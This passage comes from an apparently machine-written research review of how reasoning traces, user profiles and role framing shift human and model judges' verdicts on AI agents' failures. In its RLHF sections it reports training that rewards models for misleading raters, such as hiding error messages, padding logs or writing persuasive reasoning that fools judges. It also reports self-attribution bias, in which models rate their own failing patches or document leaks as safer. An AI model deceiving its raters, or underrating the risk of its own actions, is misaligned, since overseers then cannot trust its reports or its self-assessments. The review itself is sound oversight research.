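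Adding another party to the record can also help one side more than the other. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, participants rated the user as less of a cause but did not lower their ratings of the AI. In another experiment, they swapped the roles, and participants judged the human to be the greater cause even when the human and the AI had done the same thing. Participants were rating cause, not blame, and the developer's involvement is a relevant fact. Still, a record that leaves out the developer may be less fair to the user than to the model.

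### Separating the two effects with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much a trace ought to change an overseer's mind. Suppose the overseer begins by thinking it equally likely that the transcripts were lost because of an ambiguous instruction or because of a model error. The trace turns out to contain a line in which the agent lists two possible meanings of "the final version". Suppose also that the agent writes such a line in 60 per cent of cases where the instruction really is ambiguous, and in 20 per cent of cases where the model is in error. By Bayes' rule, the probability of model error should now be

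P(error | line) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The line is three times as likely under ambiguity as under model error, so it should cut the probability of model error from 50 per cent to 25. This is an information effect, and an overseer who stayed at 50 per cent would be ignoring evidence. The ideal view should therefore change some verdicts.

A trace may only restate the task, as in "The user wants me to clean up the thesis folder and keep the final version." If the agent opens this way in 90 per cent of cases of either kind, the restatement is not evidence for either explanation, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent. If the verdict shifts anyway, in either direction, the shift is a viewpoint effect. The restatement resembles the name and photograph that Turner and colleagues added to their footage, which hardly changed judgments of intent, so its effect could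 be just as small.

Some restatements carry information, however. If the agent normally writes about risks before it deletes anything, a trace that contains only the task is evidence that it skipped this step. It would be cleaner to add the restatement to a record that already includes the rest of the reasoning, so that the overseer cannot infer anything from what is missing.

A longer trace can distort a verdict through repetition, even when every sentence in it is relevant. Suppose the agent makes the same point about ambiguity three times. An overseer who treats each mention as fresh evidence would triple the odds against model error each time, reaching a probability of model error below four per cent. If the second and third mentions only copy the first, the probability should still be 25 per cent.

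The calculation also depends on how informative the trace is. If the agent writes about ambiguity in half of the cases where the model is in error, perhaps because training has rewarded it for sounding careful, the same line should lower the probability only to about 45 per cent. Estimating these rates would require past cases in which the cause is known. Without them, two overseers could reasonably disagree about the numbers.

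The probability that the model made an error also differs from its share of the fault. Suppose the overseer would give the model 80 per cent of the fault if it had made an error and 20 per cent if the instruction was ambiguous. If the two explanations are equally likely, the model's expected share is 50 per cent. If the informative line lowers the probability of model error to 25 per cent, the expected share becomes 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20, or 35 per cent. A drop in the model's share from 50 to 35 per cent would therefore be justified, but a drop to 25 per cent would be ten points too far. The example treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, though real failures often involve both.

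### What explanations do to blame

Experiments on explanations from AI systems are more relevant to reasoning traces. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports the largest set, three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, an AI system at a technology firm rejects a job applicant called Taylor. It gives either no explanation or one of two reasons, that she lacks the necessary experience or that she is a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the firm using it each deserved. The other two studies are set in a hospital, where an AI system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient. After an eight-hour wait, Taylor either gets medication or dies.

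When the three studies were pooled, the plain explanation did not change how much participants blamed the system, the developer or the user. Participants had noticed the explanation, since they rated the systems that gave it as better at explaining their decisions. This counts against any strong rule that showing a machine's reasons increases or reduces its blame. But the explanations were very short, like Facebook's notes about why a person is seeing an advertisement. They contained no doubts, rejected options or sequence of steps, so they probably did much less than a full trace would to draw attention to the system or to show the situation as it appeared to the system.

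The discriminatory explanation did increase blame, but mainly for people and organisations. In the hiring study, the type of explanation accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in blame of the developer and eight per cent for the firm, but its pooled effect on blame of the system was close to zero. Most of the increase is probably an information effect, because readers learned that the system used Taylor's gender, which somebody should have prevented. The results also mean that a damning line in a trace may increase blame of those who built or deployed the model, and not of the model that wrote it.

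Blame for the AI system depended much more on whether people thought a machine could be blamed. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons participants gave for their ratings. Other things being equal, participants who pointed to the machine's own part in the decision blamed the system about 1.8 points more on a scale from zero to six, while those who rejected blaming software blamed it about 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included these reasons explained 44 per cent of the variation in blame of the system, compared with three per cent without them. Since participants wrote the reasons to justify their ratings, some may be rationalisations.

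Such beliefs could hide the effect of a trace. In the business-data deletion case that Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors, only 37 per cent of responses assigned the AI system any fault. In the rest, the system's share was already zero, so a trace containing good excuses could not lower it.

An older experiment, *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), did find that a machine's explanations changed blame. It varied how autonomous a robot was and whether the robot explained its behaviour. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but they blamed the robot about as much either way. The explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous. Greater autonomy by itself led people to blame the robot more, and themselves and the other participants less.

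The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Kim and Hinds drew on observations of a delivery robot in a hospital, and Hsiung and colleagues describe nurses there who blamed co-workers for disturbing the robot when it did something they couldn't explain. An explanation could remove the reason for suspecting a colleague, which would be an information effect. In the stories by Lima and colleagues, everyone already knew that the AI system had made the decision, so a plain explanation didn't clear anyone of suspicion. A trace may therefore affect the user's share of the fault most when the record leaves it unclear who caused the failure.

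A trace could also change blame by making the model seem to have a mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments by Joo, some of which gave an AI system a name, age, height and hobby. People tended to blame an AI considerably more when they saw its mind as more human-like. A hobby has no bearing on fault, so any change in blame it caused would be close to a pure viewpoint effect. The blame given to the company behind the AI tended to fall when participants had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

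Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault people assigned to an AI system and how capable they thought AI was of planning and self-control (a correlation of 0.12) or of feeling pleasure and pain (0.11), and either correlation could be due to chance. But they asked about the capacities of the AI systems participants use every day, not the one in the story. A vivid trace might change how people see a particular model without changing their general opinion of AI.

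The most relevant recent experiments measured trust rather than blame, again with human judges. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post, with or without a short panel explaining its analysis. The panel had no reliable effect on how intelligent or human-like the assistant seemed, or on trust in its ability, integrity or goodwill. Participants were not asked to judge a failure by the assistant.

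In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who sometimes missed an invalid choice. In some versions, an AI assistant visibly caught the mistake. The adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser, but the visible corrections did not reliably increase trust in the assistant or change how people divided their trust between the two. The researchers suggest that people continued to hold the adviser responsible, which is plausible, though they did not ask about blame. The adviser also dealt with the participants directly, and so may have remained the most prominent party throughout.

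An explanation can also make a response more appealing without settling who was at fault. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies after an error. They generally preferred apologies that explained how the error happened over rote or empathic ones. But they favoured the empathic apology after a sexist career suggestion, and had no clear preference after an invented citation. The same correction followed each apology, so people were choosing between different accounts of the same failure.

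## Preference ratings: showing the model's reasoning or the user's circumstances

Raters in a preference comparison don't record who was at fault, but their judgment of fault still matters when the two responses rely on the user to different degrees. Otherwise, a low opinion of the user mostly cancels out because it applies to both responses. In the thesis case, one response might delete the folder while the other asks which drafts to keep. A rater who holds the student responsible for the loss has less reason to mark down the deletion, which narrows the gap between the responses. Showing raters a view that shifts blame towards users could therefore train a model to ask fewer questions.

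Preference data is thus an indirect measure of fault. The experiments on what raters and judges see are even less direct. They measure whether a judge accepts an answer, how plausible an answer seems, or how safe a piece of advice is, but none measures how much of the fault raters or judges would assign to each party.

### What raters see in practice

Raters for published datasets mostly see a conversation and the finished responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia released for training reward models, which learn to score responses. Raters read the conversation so far, which averaged 3.5 turns, and two candidate replies to the last message. They chose one of six strengths of preference, or rejected the pair as invalid, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use a language model.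 The procedure includes no reasoning trace and no information about the user beyond the conversation.

The researchers also prepared the data in ways that limit what it can show about fault. They removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so raters saw few of the cases in which someone might be to blame for harm. They also replaced the assistant's earlier turns with newly generated ones, so a user who had complained about a bad answer could appear to be complaining about a good one. Wang and colleagues inspected about a hundred such conversations and found that unnatural ones were rare, but a rater who saw one might well think the user unreasonable.

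Other datasets avoid describing the user by making the rater the user. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries ranked responses, first to set prompts and then to their own, under instructions to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a similar process for the public dataset PRISM, in which participants opened a conversation, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Such raters know more about their own circumstances than any profile could convey, but they also have a reason to excuse themselves. Once a developer pools the ratings, the reward model receives each response and its score without the circumstances that explained the score.

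Agents produce longer records, so the designer has to decide what to hide by default. *PADMÉ* (2026) describes an interface in which raters compare two agent conversations. Raters click buttons to see the agent's tools, the policy it had to follow and any knowledge base, but according to the instructions, they need none of this for most pairs. All raters can reach the same facts, but some facts are less prominent. A policy requiring the agent to ask before deleting files would settle much of the argument about the thesis folder, but some raters would never open the policy. However, these raters judge one named criterion at a time, and they are told that a conversation can fail its task and still be the better one on that criterion. Such a narrow question probably leaves less room for a general feeling about who was at fault.

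Researchers can also measure prominence directly instead of guessing it from the layout. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how raters read while they choose. In one pair about flavourings for beef patties, the rater spent a long time on an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon but still chose the response containing it, so looking at a line for a long time evidently doesn't mean holding it against the response.

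Any effect of the view has to be distinguished from raters' ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how models use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68 per cent of the time.

### What the designer can add

A designer can show raters the answers alone, or add the models' reasoning, a profile of the user, or both. A profile applies to both responses, so it favours one only if that response suits the user better, whereas a reasoning trace applies to a single response and can favour or harm that response alone. Showing both traces doesn't guarantee equal focus on the two models, because one trace may be much longer. An agent that immediately asks which drafts to keep may write almost no reasoning, while one that persuades itself to delete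 the folder may write 400 words.

### What model judges do with the reasoning

The most detailed evidence on adding reasoning comes from model judges. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had a model write out its reasoning before answering questions, then asked judge models whether each answer was correct. A judge saw the answer either alone or with the reasoning, and had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise.

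One set of 500 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual queries such as when Toyota first came to the United States. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2 per cent of them correctly, so a good judge should have accepted fewer than a quarter of its answers. The table gives the share of answers that each of four judges accepted, first without seeing the model's reasoning and then after seeing it. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates that Tu and colleagues report.

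| Judge | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

None of the four judges accepted both more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the pattern expected if they had simply gained information. Qwen3-8B accepted more of both, and when it saw the reasoning, it accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Claude accepted fewer of both. Its overall agreement with the truth rose from 75.8 to 84.0 per cent, but rejecting more answers tends to raise accuracy when most answers are wrong. If half the answers had been right and Claude had accepted right and wrong answers at the rates it actually did, its accuracy would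 have fallen from about 81 to 74 per cent.

Llama3-8B also became more lenient when shown the reasoning, accepting 93.2 per cent of the same answers instead of 79.8 per cent, so the effect is probably not just Qwen3-8B favouring its own model's answers. On 140 maths answers, half of them right, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 67.9 to 57.9 per cent when it was shown the reasoning, while Claude's fell only from 63.6 to 62.1 per cent.

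Strong judges can also be misled by a model's reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers to the factual questions, 46.4 per cent were right, and Claude's acceptance rate rose from 48.8 to 69.8 per cent when it was shown the reasoning. It accepted about 12 per cent of the wrong answers without the reasoning and about 63 per cent with it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning was more plausible and better organised. This possibility is worrying for training, because the model being trained may get better at writing persuasive reasoning while the judge stays the same.

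Another experiment comes closer to isolating emphasis. The researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6 per cent of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4 per cent when the statements came at the beginning and 39.2 per cent when they came at the end. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, the figures were 91.0, 61.0 and 86.0 per cent. A judge could reasonably take irrelevant statements as a sign that something had gone wrong with the model, but it is harder to justify treating them so differently according to where they appear.

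All these judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and they gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first. The direction of the effect differed between judges, and even between two writers for the same judge, so a newer judge may not behave like any of them.

Judges that reject an answer for its invalid reasoning may also be rejecting a correct answer. In the grade-school maths experiments of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6 per cent of correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. The paper adds that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

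Fault differs from correctness in this respect. A perfect judge of correctness who already knew whether Toyota arrived in 1957 would ignore the trace, because the date doesn't depend on how the model reasoned. But whether the agent deserves criticism for deleting a folder depends partly on what it had noticed beforehand, so a larger share of the change that a trace makes to blame could be justified. Tu and colleagues show that model judges can misuse a trace, but their results can't establish how much a trace should change a fault share.

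### What people do with the reasoning

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer marked as correct was the bedroom. Raters saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. The arguments gave no new evidence and only drew attention to considerations that anyone could have thought of, such as that a bedroom is private or that people often share one. The experiment is therefore fairly similar to a test of a viewpoint effect.

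The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of 200 answers and compared them with ratings from an earlier study without arguments. The table shows how much the average rating changed, first for questions about social situations and then for general ones.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
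| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Reading an argument for an answer made people find wrong answers more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs an argument. The model raters instead rated right answers higher when they saw a supporting argument, so a model judge may be a poor substitute for people in this case. If human raters react to reasoning traces in the same way, a careful defense of a harmless action in the trace could make the action look suspicious.

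Even when people saw both arguments, they rated right answers about 0.7 points below the baseline, so giving each side equal space may not make a view neutral. The drop may partly reflect that right answers started near the top of the scale, with more room to fall, and that the baseline ratings came from different people at an earlier date. An argument that a model writes on request is also more one-sided than a typical reasoning trace, so a trace may well have a smaller effect.

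The format of the reasoning also affects how well people spot errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to the same problems in six formats. Every original solution reached the correct answer, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them. Participants found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1 per cent of the time with a format that states a plan and then carries it out. They also wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of the sound solutions in the step-by-step format and 19.2 per cent in the planned format. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format overall (26 per cent, against 22 per cent for step-by-step).

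Participants had most often named a format that splits the problem into smaller ones as best for locating errors, but Lim and colleagues found that it had the highest rate of false alarms, 20.8 per cent. A false alarm is the closest thing in this study to unfair blame, because the participant faulted reasoning that had no errors. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the formats also differed in length and wording and each person checked only one problem. Still, asking raters which display they like best looks like a bad way to choose one.

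Raters may not examine the reasoning closely once they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's verdict and trusted it more were less likely to detect errors in its reasoning. This is a correlation, and missing an error could also have led them to agree. But a rater who had already decided that the student was careless might skim the agent's reasoning and miss the line where it considered asking her.

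Adding a trace makes the display longer, and length alone could influence raters. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that response length, formatting and refusal wording tracked people's ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities the survey asked about, such as factuality and safety. But Palta and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of an argument and how far it moved a rating. People may care more about the length of an answer they have to use than about the length of the material beside it.

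PRISM also gives a reason to doubt raters' own accounts of what influenced their ratings. Participants who said they valued a quality tended to favour models that other people saw as strong on it, but they did not favour individual responses that scored higher on the text measure of that quality. A rater who sincerely says that fairness to the user matters most may still be responding to tone or layout, much as the groups who discussed the filmed confessions never mentioned the camera.

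### Judging advice with the user in view

Showing a judge a profile of the user can greatly change its verdict. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of fictional users with low, medium and high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income, debts, illnesses and social network. OpenAI's o3 then judged the safety of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, either for an unspecified user or for a user with one of these profiles.

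For highly vulnerable users, the safety score for the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") once the judge saw the profile. For users of medium vulnerability, scores for health advice fell by about a point and scores for financial advice hardly changed. For users with few vulnerabilities, scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Much of this is surely because the judge had more relevant information. For example, advice to save a little more each month may harm someone who is skipping meals, though it is fine for someone with a steady salary.

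The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the two sets of instructions differed in more than the profile. The judge with the profile first had to search the user's finances, family, health, education, location and identity for constraints and vulnerabilities. It could also score one point lower than the ordinary rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with strong resources. Up to half of the two-point drop could therefore come from that allowance. Having to look for vulnerabilities may also have led the judge to give them more weight. A cleaner comparison would give the judge the same profile with the ordinary instructions, but Kempermann and colleagues didn't run one. They also didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts.

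A lower safety score doesn't mean that the model is more to blame, because the judge was told that the AI did not know the user's background. Whether the model is at fault depends on whether it should have asked about it, and the safety score doesn't separate this from how badly the advice might turn out.

The second part of the study addresses this point indirectly, by adding one, three or five facts about the user's circumstances to the question. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below those from the judge without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that experts considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same. When the model has the facts and still gives unsuitable advice, it is easier to argue that the model is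 at fault.

Extra text about the user doesn't always sway a model judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests safety judges with irrelevant information added to the request, and finds that the accuracy of most judges hardly changes. Stray facts did affect the judges of Tu and colleagues, but those facts were inside the model's reasoning, where they suggest a malfunction, unlike a stray fact beside a user's request. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a viewpoint effect, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions.

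Kempermann and colleagues studied circumstances that make a user easier to harm. A record of misuse could instead shift blame towards the user. Suppose a user asks how much of a common medicine is dangerous, the model gives a weak warning, and someone is poisoned. If the profile describes a worried parent, the user's purpose looks innocent and readers focus on the model's warning. Most readers would probably put most of the blame on the user if the profile showed a week of messages about harming a neighbour. Similarly, in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, people blamed the user far more than the AI when the user had ordered the crime.

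The same record can also count against the model if the model could see it, because an assistant that answered despite having those messages in its history looks much worse than one that saw only the question. In a preference comparison, a rater who reads the record might blame the user more and still rank the refusal further above the harmful answer. A developer therefore couldn't infer how raters assign blame from how they rank responses, or the reverse.

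Some records of misuse are irrelevant to the case. If the student once asked the agent to help her cheat in an exam, that is not evidence of whether she authorised the deletion of her transcripts. If the record still makes raters judge the agent more leniently, that is a viewpoint effect, even though the record is true.

### How the view enters training

For a rater who sees only part of what happened, Lang and colleagues put the rater's beliefs into the choice formula. The rater then prefers the response behind view o to the one behind view o′ with probability

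P = σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]).

G gives the true worth of each possible outcome, and B gives the probability the rater assigns to each outcome after seeing a view. (B·G)(o) is therefore the worth the rater expects after seeing view o. Suppose a rater reads that the thesis folder is now tidy and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent removed only duplicates, which would be worth 2, and a 10 per cent chance that it destroyed something important, worth −8. The expected worth is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8, or 1. If a different layout makes the danger more vivid and raises the rater's 10 per cent to 30, the expected worth of the same deletion falls to −1.

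B can be any set of probabilities, so the formula covers beliefs that come from emphasis as well as from facts. Lang and colleagues prove that, when comparisons are unlimited and the rater's view depends only on what happened, training favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater on average. If no behaviour both looks best and is best, the behaviour that training selects must make the rater overestimate the results more than the truly best behaviour would, give up real value to stop the rater underestimating them, or do both.

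Hiding an error message is an example of the overestimate. Lang and colleagues illustrate the other defect with an agent whose log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If a rater takes the missing output to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Raters who see reasoning traces could similarly reward a model for writing out precautions the task didn't need or doubts it never acts on.

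An example shows how much an unequal display could distort ratings. Let β be 1, and suppose that asking which drafts to keep is truly worth 1 more than deleting the folder. A rater who judges this gap accurately chooses the better response with probability σ(1), or 73 per cent. Now suppose that showing the reasoning behind a response adds 1.5 to its apparent worth purely through emphasis. The number is invented, and its sign is a guess, since the reasoning could instead make the model look worse.

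| Reasoning shown | Gap the rater sees | Raters choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither response | 1.0 | 73% |
| Only the rival's | −0.5 | 38% |
| Only the better response's | 2.5 | 92% |
| Both | 1.0 | 73% |

If half of the comparisons show neither trace and half show only the rival's, raters choose the better response about 55 per cent of the time. A reward model trained without data on which traces were shown will fit that figure with a reward gap of about 0.22, because σ(0.22) is 0.55. It still ranks the two responses correctly, but the gap is less than a quarter of the actual difference between them. If more than about 65 per cent of the comparisons show only the rival's reasoning, the ranking reverses, and training starts to favour the deletion.

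Alternating which response's reasoning appears would help only partly. If each trace appears alone in half of the comparisons, raters choose the better response 65 per cent of the time, and the learned gap is about 0.62. The better response still ranks higher, but the gap is too small because the S-shaped curve flattens out, so the favourable display adds fewer votes than the unfavourable one removes. Showing both traces restores the full gap only if both provide the same boost, and a long, fluent trace may well provide a larger boost than a two-line one.

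The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68 per cent of their choices. If their two choices were independent, people who pick their favoured response 80 per cent of the time would repeat about that many, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. A viewpoint effect of 1.5 would be large enough to cancel a typical preference in that group. An effect of 0.2 would be hard to detect with so few raters, but it would still push training in the same direction every time the display appeared.

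The example also assumes that the whole shift of 1.5 is unjustified. If the rival's reasoning shows that the agent had checked for a backup before deleting anything, part of the shift is an information effect that the developer should keep.

### Crediting what the rater believed

If a developer knew how each view changed a rater's beliefs, training could account for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of an agent installing software, with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training did not find the best behaviour in any of the four. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal what the rater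 thought of the suppression. The researchers also proved that, without such ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs leads to only a small mistake about what the rater values.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a model in which a rater judges a few features of the behaviour and adds up their value. This is more realistic than assuming that raters hold probabilities over every possible sequence of commands. In their example, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for this belief could infer that people like grasping, instead of rewarding the robot for hovering. In the thesis case, a rater might mark down the agent because they believe it knew about the transcripts. The developer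 should then learn that raters dislike an agent knowingly destroying somebody's work, which gives the model little information about a deletion it made in ignorance.

In this theory, the developer can work out what raters value if the raters' beliefs about the different views cover enough combinations of features. This is a modest reason to show raters several kinds of view, since a single view may leave the developer unable to tell how much raters value each of two features. Lang and Forré suggest that large language models could help to represent what raters believe, but the work is entirely theoretical so far.

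Another difficulty is specific to blame. Both papers treat a rater's values as fixed and attribute mistaken feedback to mistaken beliefs about what happened. But a rater could understand exactly what the agent and the student each did, and still weigh the agent's part more heavily because it filled most of the screen. Correcting only for false beliefs would leave that extra weight in place and treat it as part of the rater's values.

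## Model judges: how role and narrator change the verdict

Someone who uses a model judge can give it a viewpoint without changing the facts. The instructions can tell the judge that it was the agent, or that it is reviewing another agent's work. The action can appear in the judge's own earlier message or in a message from the user. The account of what happened can also be told by one of the people involved.

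All the judges in the experiments below were models. Some researchers asked them to identify the main cause of a failure, others to judge the risk or correctness of an action, and others to say who was in the wrong in a quarrel between people. The last question is the closest to blame, but none of the quarrels involved an AI system.

### The judge's role

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show the actor-observer asymmetry. Their Ambiguous Failure Benchmark contains 200 records of an agent's work going wrong, each with one plausible cause inside the agent, such as faulty logic, and one outside it, such as a vague instruction or poor data. Half involve a person and an agent, and half involve an agent that plans and another that carries out the plan. In one record, close to the thesis case, an agent is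 asked to "clean up the code" in a file with unused functions. It removes 12 lines and updates no tests. The request was vague, but the agent could have asked what it covered.

Each model judged every record twice, once after being told that it had done the work itself and once after being told that it was reviewing another agent. Each time, it had to choose between an internal and an outside cause. The table gives counts out of 100 records of each type. "Excused as actor only" means the model named an outside cause when it was the agent and an internal one when it was the reviewer.

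| Model | Person and agent: excused as actor only | Reverse | Agent's fault both times | Two agents: excused as actor only | Reverse | Agent's fault both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 23 | 5 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 31 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
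| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 25 | 4 | 28 |

When the record included a person, GPT-5 attributed the failure to the agent 73 times in the agent's role and 94 times in the reviewer's role.

A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Li and colleagues report only one run per role, so they have no direct measure of this noise. But if the role made no difference, noise should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. GPT-5's split of 22 changes to 1 is much too lopsided for noise alone, as a significance test would confirm. Its split of 23 to 10 for pairs of agents is less clear, since noise could account for about 20 of those 33 changes. The paper's headline figure, that switching perspectives triggers the asymmetry in over 20 per cent of cases for most models, includes changes in both directions. Even so, the rate exceeds 20 per cent for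 only three of the six models when one party is a person.

When one party is a person, GPT-5.1's role seems to have almost no effect on its verdicts, which Li and colleagues credit to its greater capability. But it found the agent at fault from both roles in 94 of those cases, which left little room for the role to matter. With two agents it had no such strong leaning, and in 23 cases it excused the agent only when judging as the actor, the same number as GPT-5. Its consistency in cases involving a person may therefore come mostly from a tendency to fault the agent.

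That habit may be partly fair, because the agent in the records never asks a question and so is easy to fault. GPT-5.1 also wrote the records, under instructions that the agent should never seem confused and should confidently deliver something the user didn't need.

The forced choice doesn't measure how much each judgment changed. Lowering the agent's share of the cause from 55 to 45 per cent would count as one changed verdict, and so would lowering it from 90 to 10. Judges also can't record that the two causes matter equally. An outside cause isn't necessarily the user's fault.

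The roles may also have changed which question the judges were answering. For the records with a person, the instructions cast the actor as a helpful assistant and the observer as a quality reviewer, whose job is to find what the agent should do better next time. A judge in that role might name the agent's mistake because it is the one the agent's developer can fix, rather than because the agent deserves more of the blame.

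Since the records are ambiguous by design, they can't show which role misleads the judge. Li and colleagues therefore also used questions about financial reports, where the true cause of a wrong answer was known. The fault lay with the model that wrote the answer if it had the necessary evidence, and outside that model if a search program had failed to supply it. QwQ-32B still changed its attribution with its role in 18.1 per cent of cases. It found the right cause 54.9 per cent of the time with a role and 53.1 per cent without one, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. However, the instructions asked for a defensive agent or a critical reviewer, so some of the change was probably just the result of following them. The researchers then trained a small model to give the same answer from either role.

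### The action's place in the conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions that appeared in different places in a conversation. In the baseline, a user's message presented the action at the start of a new conversation. In the other versions, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it within a single response. The researchers define self-attribution bias as rating an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it.

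The clearest results concern software patches, because automated tests had already established which ones worked. Models rated how correct each patch was, and Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

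When models rated their own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. This means the chance of ranking a failing patch above a passing one rose from about 1 in 100 to about 11 in 100. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

The models rated their own patches higher but less accurately. Extra information about a patch, such as the intent behind it, should have made the ratings more accurate, so it probably doesn't explain the higher ratings. The increase went mostly to failing patches rather than evenly to everything the models wrote.

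Telling the judge who wrote a patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues kept some insecure patches in the user's message and told the judge that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average risk ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The large drop in perceived risk came when the model rated a patch that it had actually written and that appeared in its own turn. The effect was usually much weaker for patches by other models, although ratings also shifted in some computer-use scenarios where the judge had not produced the action.

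A statement of authorship had little effect here, whereas a sentence about the judge's role was enough to change verdicts in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark. The benchmark forced a choice between two causes that its designers had tried to make equally plausible, so a shift of half a point could easily change the verdict. It also gave some judges a job to do, as well as telling them who had done the work.

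Average ratings can hide extreme cases. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and asked about correctness and risk, not fault. Their results suggest that if the student asked her agent in the same conversation whether the deletion had been safe, it might well underrate the danger, but they don't show that it would blame her instead of itself.

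### Whose account the judge reads

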